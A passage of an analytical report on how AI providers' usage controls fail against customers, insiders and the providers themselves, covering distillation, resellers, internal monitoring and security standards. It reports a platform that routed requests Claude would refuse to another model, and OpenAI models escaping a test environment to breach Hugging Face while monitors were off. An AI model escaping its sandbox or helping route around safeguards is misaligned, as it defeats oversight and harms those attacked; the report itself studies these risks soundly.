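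Anthropic discovered the platform after a classifier blocked a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention arrangement, where they described their scientific customers as sensitive to being blocked. Without those accounts, Anthropic would probably have learned much less. In May 2026 it banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

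A developer may also have only a partial record of a model's use when another company's cloud serves it. Who monitors depends on the model and the contract. Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it sells, but Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable and Mythos also applies on other companies' clouds. The biology cases involved other Claude models. In February, Anthropic reported that copying networks were splitting their traffic between its API and third-party clouds, so neither Anthropic nor a cloud company would necessarily have a full record of an operation.

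Resellers add another company between the provider and the user. The US agencies warn that services offering many companies' models through one connection automatically obscure information about the user. Infobae reports that OpenAI's new usage policies, in force from 20 November 2026, require such services to get OpenAI's approval in advance, but not apps that only build a model into their own product. This gives OpenAI some control over legitimate resellers, but resellers that use false identities are unlikely to apply.

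### Users who go elsewhere

A user blocked on one model can sometimes switch to a weaker one from the same company. One researcher working on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block that kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards didn't stop the research, but they probably reduced what Claude contributed to it.

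The life-science platform automated the switch with a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Its developers also wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code. The developers had presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals, a goal many honest software companies share.

Stricter controls at one company can push copying towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. IBTimes UK relays a report from The Information, a technology news outlet, that DeepSeek and Moonshot moved to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) says that by December The Information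 was reporting that Google had become the main target and was banning suspicious accounts. The reports about Astra and Gemini rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account of Zhipu.

Outside users can also turn to open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trailed closed ones by about four months. If that gap held for hacking, a skill that first appeared in a closed model released in June would be available without monitoring by October. The gap for hacking may be different, since the estimate is an average across many abilities. Still, it suggests that control over a closed model delays many kinds of misuse by months rather than years.

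Copying can shorten the delay. Anthropic warns that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if its maker then publishes the weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the copier may not need to ask about dangerous subjects, because a model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work for attacks. OpenAI tested this by training some copies of a starting model on what users normally see, including summaries of the original's reasoning, and others on the original's exact reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that training on the exact reasoning generally produced better scores on hacking tests. Providers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep the reasoning hidden.

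### When the controls stop the wrong people

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had done it during an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder using leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

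OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlled data sharing, uses the case in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* to argue that the provider lacked a way to check who was asking. Its account matches Hugging Face's on the main facts but makes the refusal sound more complete than it was. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face also had reason to like the alternative, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. Hugging Face said that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

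OpenMined proposes that a customer in this position send verifiable proof of its identity, the origin of its logs and its reason for asking, so that the provider could grant a narrow exception. The proposal relies on OpenMined's own technology and has no results yet, but it suits this case because a victim can show that the logs came from its own servers. It would help less with the toxin research, where Anthropic already knew a good deal about the researchers and still could not determine the work's purpose. The proof would also have to be ready before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves, which is practical only for organisations with the hardware.

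A mistaken account ban can do more damage than a blocked request, because the user can lose saved conversations and unfinished work while the account is closed. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected social-media complaints in November about a wave of closed OpenAI accounts. Many belonged to people who had resold or shared access, but some users said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented, so the scale and the reason are unclear. The article also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, the study of how finished software works, then restored the account 11 days later with an apology.

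Another measure, which the US agencies recommend, is to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers so that the copied data is worth less. Customers may have more trouble noticing this one, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without being told, as under the plan that Anthropic dropped for Fable 5.

### What terms of use add

Providers forbid misuse in their terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that American courts would enforce much of this. A licence gives permission to use something the licensor owns, and they think copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its answers. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free. Terms against building a competing model are weaker than terms against harmful use because they may also conflict with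 competition law. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so if a customer posts answers online, a stranger who never agreed to the terms can train a model on them.

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had tried to enforce its terms by anything stronger than suspending accounts. They only partly regretted this, because enforceable terms could also deter honest research and restrict competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are illegal.

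The company behind a closed model can close a customer's account without going to court, and it explains in its terms when it will do so. The legal weakness matters once someone has stopped using the service and kept the model's answers.

Events in 2026 mostly support Henderson and Lemley on that point. Anthropic says that SenseTime, the kind of stranger they had in mind, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. OpenAI's November policies forbid using its models' answers to train a rival, and also cover anyone who commissions the work or does it for somebody else. These policies seem unlikely to bind a buyer who never had an OpenAI account. In their public accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise bans, technical defences and warnings to other companies and governments. Anthropic has also asked Congress to penalise laboratories that copy American models, which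 would replace private terms with public law, as Henderson and Lemley recommended. Where copiers use stolen cards and keys, prosecutors may have a case that doesn't depend on the terms.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the companies asking for this protection themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

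### Whether a leaky control is worth having

A control can fail sometimes and still be useful if it makes misuse harder, leaves a record or lets the provider act later. Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, each measuring its own defences, give some support to the idea that controls make misuse harder. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data that copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned their accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

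Evading the controls must have cost grey-market resellers something, but as of July 2026 it had not made access expensive for their customers. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that Chinese users were paying as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little because they collect free sign-up credits, split subscriptions among several people and sell records of their customers' exchanges. When an identity check gets in the way, some recruit people in low-income countries to complete it in person.

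How much a partial control helps also depends on the harm. Suppose a weapons project needs ten answers and a filter lets each one through half the time. Someone who tries once for each answer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten. Retrying improves the odds but gives the provider more chances to notice. Someone copying the model can use whatever gets through. If safeguards had stopped 90% of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the remaining 15 million would have been close to the total for all three laboratories in February.

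Records have helped Anthropic identify the people behind some campaigns. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. Whether those responsible face consequences depends on whether a government can and will act. Uren notes that in June the United States held off putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The same kind of records pose a greater risk to an extortionist whose local police cooperate with American investigators.

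## Insiders who can go around the controls

Customers have to accept the provider's controls because they can reach the model only through the provider's service. When the homework app sends a question, the provider checks the account, runs a classifier on the question and logs it. A researcher at the company can load the same weights on a research computer and type the question there. The classifier on the public service never receives it, and there is no customer account to close.

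Companies need some people who can go around the controls, because training the model, measuring what it can do, adjusting the classifiers and reading flagged exchanges all require more access than a customer has. An employer can limit how many people have each kind of access and put separate controls on the routes they use. But a bounty trial on the public service provides almost no evidence of how well those separate controls work.

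### Five kinds of access

An insider who can copy the weights can do anything with them that an outside thief could. The files are very large, so the company may notice the transfer, but an employee who only wants to use the weights at work doesn't have to move them.

An insider who can retrain the model can alter it for everyone, including customers of the official service. They could weaken its refusals or give it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Classifiers that look for weapons or hacking would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in slanted business advice.

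An employee with permission to use an unguarded model can get answers that the public model would refuse, but this permission doesn't let them copy or change the model.

A person who can change the usage layer's settings can exempt an account from a classifier, raise the score at which the classifier blocks, or rewrite the standing instructions that a product sends to the model with every request. A person with access to the logs can read what customers wrote, but can't use that access to make the model do anything. If they can also delete entries, they can hide other misuse.

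The table compares these kinds of access with the controls that apply to customers. "No" means the control does not restrain an insider with that access.

| Insider's access | Vetting, rate limits and bans | Classifiers on the public service | Refusals trained into the model | The provider's usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | No | No | Yes, until someone retrains the copy | No, once the copy runs elsewhere |
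| Retraining | No | Only when customers use the retrained model | No, the insider can train them out | Only when customers use the retrained model |
| Unguarded model | Only the employer's own limits on staff | Only if the company also runs them internally | No, if the developer left them out | Only if the company records internal use |
| Settings of the usage layer | The insider may be able to lift them | The insider may be able to weaken them | Yes | Yes, unless the insider can switch off logging |
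| Logs | No | No | No | Only if the company records who opens them |

An engineer who can change only the usage layer's settings will find trained refusals harder to get around than the layer's other controls. But trained refusals do little to stop requests that the model has no reason to refuse.

Limits on employees' access matter even at a company where every employee is honest, because an outsider who steals an employee's login gets that employee's access. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees. They reached some internal systems, including the shared repository that contains most of OpenAI's code, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI thanked the researchers and says the repository does not contain model weights. Other independent researchers describe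 flaws that would have let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article.

### Why companies keep unguarded models

Developers can provide a model without its usual safeguards either by leaving the refusals out in training, which produces a helpful-only model, or by switching off the classifiers around the ordinary model. Anthropic's Glasswing partners use a mild form of the second arrangement. Both safeguards are missing when an employee tests a helpful-only model with no classifiers.

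Safety work depends on unguarded models. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. To measure the danger, the company therefore has to remove the refusals. Developers also need unguarded models to build and test classifiers, as Sharma and colleagues did. Deleting these models would make it harder for a company to protect its public one.

The same models would be useful to a dishonest employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious insider might strip a model's filters and have it run a massive cyberattack, or use a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. Nobody has publicly documented a case of either.

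The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what an insider could have used. Transformer reports that the models that carried it out included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, and they broke out of the test environment without anyone telling them to. An employee who did tell them to attack a company could presumably have got at least as much help. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for misbehaving models, which might have caught the attack, were not active in those tests.

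According to the New York Times article, two employees had warned OpenAI executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees say the executives told them testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The US Justice Department charged him with secretly intercepting conversations or trying to. Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, an Associated Press report, says the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded him about six times in September near the room, which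 he had no authority to use.

These are allegations. Prothom Alo's *ওপেনএআইয়ে আড়ি পাতার অভিযোগ, গ্রেপ্তার সৌদি প্রকৌশলী* reports that his lawyer will contest the charge and objects to prosecutors presenting his Saudi nationality as a sign that he is untrustworthy or likely to flee.

A court filing described by Reuters says he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees. He allegedly searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* reports that prosecutors also claim a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia.

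If the filing is right, the internal tool worked as intended. An assistant planning an executive's trip might ask the same questions, and an employee needs no jailbreak to ask them. The complaint also describes questions about building and hiding a recorder, sent from a chatbot account associated with the accused employee's wife. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, the public filing does not identify the chatbot.

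OpenAI found the recorder in a physical security sweep, then used its own models to help investigate it. The company says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone misused an unguarded model, but it does suggest how much an employee might learn with ordinary search access and a badge.

### Two convictions

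Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The US Department of Justice first charged him with stealing trade secrets and later added charges of economic espionage. Reuters reports that a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

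The verdict establishes the theft, but not every detail of the original indictment, which described uploads over almost a year. According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, Google noticed when Ding moved another batch of files while he was in China. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* adds that three days after he resigned, Google learned he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as a Chinese company's chief executive. A colleague had been scanning his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there, so Google's record of who entered the building was wrong.

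Ding took information about the machines that train and run models. There is no public report that he took a model's weights. The uploads did not have to pass through a model, so a classifier on the usage layer could not have stopped them.

In an older case, a jury in 2022 convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, on charges connected with spying for Saudi Arabia. Gizmodo's *Lawsuit Accuses Twitter of Helping Saudi Arabia Pursue Online Dissidents* reports that he looked up users' data and sent it to Saudi officials. The lawsuit claims that Twitter ignored warnings about spies among its staff, but the conviction does not establish that.

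AI providers also have a lot of private information about their users. A person may tell a chatbot about an illness or a plan to leave the country without ever posting it publicly. Providers use 30-day logs to find abusers, but a dishonest reviewer could use the same logs to look up what users have said.

### A change to Grok's instructions

The fourth case involved the settings of the usage layer. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's message. The company said the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process.

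An edit to the model's instructions, without any retraining, changed what a very large number of people read until users noticed and xAI reversed it. A subtler edit might have lasted much longer.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours. Publication lets outsiders look for a suspicious instruction, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Review should stop one employee acting alone, provided that nobody can skip it.

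xAI itself found that the change was unauthorized. The company did not publicly name the person responsible, and outsiders could not check who had ordered it. An unauthorized change can look the same to users as one ordered by the company's leaders.

### How much a handful of cases can show

These cases show that employees of technology companies sometimes abuse their access, and that the abuse can last for months, but they don't show how common it is. The public hears about such abuse only if someone notices it and the company or a prosecutor discloses it. A careful thief who copied a model's weights would leave the original in place, so the company might see no sign of the theft.

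None of the four is a proven case of an employee stealing a leading model's weights or using an unguarded model to harm anyone. The argument that insiders might do so rests partly on an analogy with Ding and Abouammo, who took other things. The analogy seems good on motive, because weights are worth at least as much to a foreign government as data-centre files, but it is weaker on opportunity, because companies may guard weights more closely than documents.

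A clean record over a few years is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 employees have access that would allow serious misuse, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting it in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 10% in one year and about 39% over five years, so most companies in that position would still have had no attempt after five years. Reducing the group to 50 people would cut the yearly chance to about 0.5%, which is why security advice usually begins with giving fewer people access.

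### What security standards promise about insiders

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker a company at that level could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and organised cybercrime groups. Level 4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 the operations those agencies treat as top priorities.

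A state can recruit or threaten a company's employees as well as hack its servers. A company at level 3 might therefore stop an employee acting alone but still lose its model weights to an employee acting for a government.

In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", a category that included employees with access to systems that process model weights. The standard still applied to employees without such access. Anthropic was open about this limit, and a promise to stop people whose jobs require them to handle the weights would have been hard to keep. But the amendment excluded the employees who could most easily take the weights, probably including many senior engineers.

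OpenAI's public statements are less specific. ITPro quotes the company as saying it has "insider-risk programs", and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's security programme protects against insiders, criminals and states. Neither statement specifies which insiders OpenAI expects to stop.

A company's actual controls may also be weaker than it promises. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of Reuters' sources said the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August 2026.

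The main argument against tighter limits is that they slow research. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture among their staff to attract researchers and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. If he is right about the pressure, companies will tend to give people more access than their jobs need.

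State laws do not say how good a developer's safeguards must be. California's SB 53, the only such law in effect as of July 2026 according to Transformer, requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers also send the state regular reports on that risk, but the public cannot read them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

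### OpenAI's monitoring of internal use

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of models inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". Tools let a model do more than write an answer, such as run code, open files or browse the internet. For internal use without tools, OpenAI promises only to cover most settings, so an employee's written conversation with a model might not be monitored.

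OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a staged system broadly similar to the classifiers on public traffic. Probes read the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

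This costs much more than a probe on customer traffic. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

The reported results are about models, not insiders. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already knew about. The system also flagged a real escape in September within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside evaluators found gaps in an earlier version that could have hidden some agents' actions, and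 they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the gaps.

### Would it catch a person?

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier version of the monitoring system that checks an agent's behaviour in two ways. The first check compares the behaviour with what the user wanted, so an agent that faithfully helps a thief passes. The second compares it with the company's security and compliance rules, which apply whatever the user wanted.

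The system might catch some dishonest employees as a side effect, because its investigators look for data theft, unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If an employee told Codex to send restricted files to an outside address, the transfer should look as suspicious as if the model had done it on its own.

Monitoring seems much less likely to catch an employee who asks for information that the job already permits, as in the alleged searches about executives' travel. Employees who test safeguards are even harder to catch, because their job is to ask models for forbidden things. If someone uploads files by hand, as Ding could have done, or edits a classifier's settings without an agent's help, the monitoring system has no agent to examine. The company then needs ordinary security, such as file-transfer alerts and records of who changed what.

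Stricter monitoring of staff may also flag whistleblowers, because an employee who gathers documents to report wrongdoing may look much like one who gathers them to sell. If the company's own security team investigates both, people with something to report may keep quiet.

The person who receives the alert matters as much as what triggers it. OpenAI has used several arrangements in 2026:

| System | Who receives the alert | Source |
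|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents, March | Human reviewers, after the session has ended | Tarre |
| Long-running internal model, July | The user, who can continue if the alarm seems false | OpenAI |
| Training and testing, August | Safety, security and research teams | OpenAI |
| Internal monitoring, October | Security and training teams | NDTV Profit |
| Selected use by customers, October | The user, or the customer's own security team | NDTV Profit |

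The July arrangement makes sense if the user is honest and the model has gone wrong. If the user is misbehaving, the alert goes to that same user, who can carry on. The August and October designs suit that case better because an alert about an internal job goes to more than one team. In August, OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that high-priority alerts typically arrive within 15 minutes, and that some critical ones can pause the work automatically. An insider on one of the teams would still get the warning, but would have to persuade the other recipients that it was false.

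A system that OpenAI introduced in November may restrain employees more directly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job must get an identifier from a central service called Control Room. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run. Before the model produces output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

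OpenAI put this check in the shared software that runs models because researchers constantly change the code for their own jobs and could otherwise remove the check by deleting a line. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company also continually looks for models running outside the system. These controls cover the way researchers run models, but they cannot reach a copy of the weights on somebody else's machines. They also do not bind the engineers who maintain Control Room unless a change to it needs a second person's approval and leaves a record that the engineers cannot erase.

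## Why the provider is not bound by its own controls

An engineer who secretly exempts a friend's account from a classifier breaks the company's rules, and the company can withdraw the exemption and dismiss the engineer. If the chief executive orders the same exemption, the engineer changes the same setting, but nobody breaks a rule.

Companies catch dishonest employees by comparing what someone did with what the company allowed. That comparison doesn't help when the company's leaders approved the act. If xAI's leaders had ordered the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions and sent it through review, the edit would have been authorized.

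### The argument in four steps

1. The provider writes the rules for using its model, runs the monitoring, holds the logs and decides who gets an exception.
2. The provider can therefore remove any part of the usage layer without anyone else's consent.
3. A control binds a party only if that party cannot remove it alone.
4. So the usage layer does not bind the provider.

Step 1 largely describes how the business works. It has exceptions, since Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it sells and some of Anthropic's customers will hold their own monitoring data. But these exceptions concern customers' requests and don't put an outsider between a company's leaders and the models it runs internally.

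Step 3 is partly a choice about what "bind" should mean. The strict meaning is the right one if the worry is a leadership that has made up its mind, because such a leadership can switch off the controls, just as someone determined to stay in bed can switch off an alarm. One could call this meaning too strict, since alarms still get people up even though they are easy to switch off. In the same way, a classifier on internal use may catch a chief executive's careless request, and having to ask for an exception may give a hasty executive time to reconsider.

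Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Leaders who removed a control might lose the public's trust, need help from staff who refuse to give it, or break a contract or a law. Any of these could leave them less free to remove controls than the argument assumes.

### Reputation and the pledge to pause

A company has something to lose by breaking a public promise of restraint. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, first published in 2023, for managing catastrophic risks. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. The company dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

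Anthropic explains why in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

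These may be good reasons to change the policy, but they also show how little the pledge could bind a company that had come to think it unwise. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any pleas for release. The ropes hold him because somebody else would have to untie them, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge on its own.

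The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. The research group GovAI had a "rather negative" first reaction, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It also promised to match competitors' protections when those work better and cost about the same.

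So concern for its reputation probably influenced how Anthropic made the change, and perhaps what it offered in return, but it did not prevent the change. Reputation should restrain leaders even less when they make an exception inside the company, because outsiders cannot criticise an exception they never hear about.

### Staff who object

A chief executive rarely knows how to switch off a classifier, so they usually have to ask staff to do it. If the staff refuse, the leadership cannot remove the control on its own, and step 2 is false.

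In 2026, OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored testing months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Those employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response. In a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted, two employees say that workers raised such concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. According to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

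Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company has internal channels for reporting safety problems and keeps improving its security practices, but recognises "a need to move faster". He said it had slowed some AI development. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, relied on messages it had seen and on employees who were not authorized to speak publicly. But in its reply, as the article gives it, OpenAI does not dispute that the exchange took place. The article also does not mention any rule that the executives broke by going ahead. They had the authority to weigh a safety warning against a release date, and they gave priority to the date.

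The same article describes a case in which staff got their way. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. By then the attack on Hugging Face had set off a worldwide argument about AI safety, so the leadership had strong reasons of its own to agree to what the researchers wanted.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a July petition urging Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development. Fortune (2026) later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Employees and at least one chief executive were asking for an outside limit, which suggests that neither expected the companies to restrain themselves.

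Staff are more likely to be able to stop a plan that needs many of them. Suppose each person asked has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If a plan needs 20 people, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99%. If it needs two, the chance is 36%, and the chief executive can ask somebody else if one refuses. Changing how a whole company trains its models takes many people, while making an exception to a filter may take only one or two.

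### Contracts and the Cursor decision

A provider also makes promises to its customers, who can sue if it breaks them. In August 2026, OpenAI showed that such a contract can prevent some things but leaves much to the provider's discretion.

Cursor is a coding tool that let programmers use models from several companies, including OpenAI. In mid-August, Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, finished buying Cursor. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. As evidence, it said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

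The contract did restrict OpenAI's right to cancel to a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. European law gave Cursor little more protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider ends the service.

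OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended Cursor's access when the November deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the more capable Astra and Sol 6.2. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their answers. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI neither explained the reversal nor described the protections in detail. It also relays TechCrunch's guesses, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

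OpenAI's complaint about broken terms was specific, and a provider needs to be able to drop a customer it distrusts. But SpaceX also competes with OpenAI, and Musk had sued OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about misuse and how much about rivalry. OpenAI did not accuse the programmers who use Cursor of anything, but they nearly lost access to its models because SpaceX had bought the tool. They kept that access under terms they cannot read.

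Contracts are limited as a check on the provider mainly by who signs them. SpaceX could have sued over notice or service, but no customer has a contract that covers what OpenAI's leaders do with its models inside the company.

### What the law adds

The law is the clearest exception to step 2, because a company cannot repeal it. A chief executive who used an internal model to break into a rival's computers would commit a crime, even if company policy allowed it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the civil and criminal liability that AI companies would face for serious damage "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

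That kind of law punishes harm afterwards and doesn't usually require the company to filter or log its leaders' own use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies. In September, the heads of leading AI companies promised the White House they would "self-police", which leaves the same people in charge of the controls. California's SB 53 likewise leaves developers to describe their own safeguards.

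Anthropic also warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, Tom's Hardware reports. This disclosure does not limit what the company may do.

The threat of prosecution also depends on evidence. Investigators can demand a company's logs, but they cannot read a conversation that nobody recorded.

### A chief executive asks for an unlogged session

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a large AI company asks for two hours alone with its strongest internal model, with no filters and no record of the conversation. The fictional company has the kinds of staff and systems that real providers describe.

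| What the request requires | Who has to act | What record might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the strongest model | An engineer who can grant permission | The new permission, and a two-hour computing job |
| No trained refusals | Perhaps nobody else, if testers already have a helpful-only version | The name of the version that ran |
| No classifiers | Whoever runs internal monitoring | A change to the settings |
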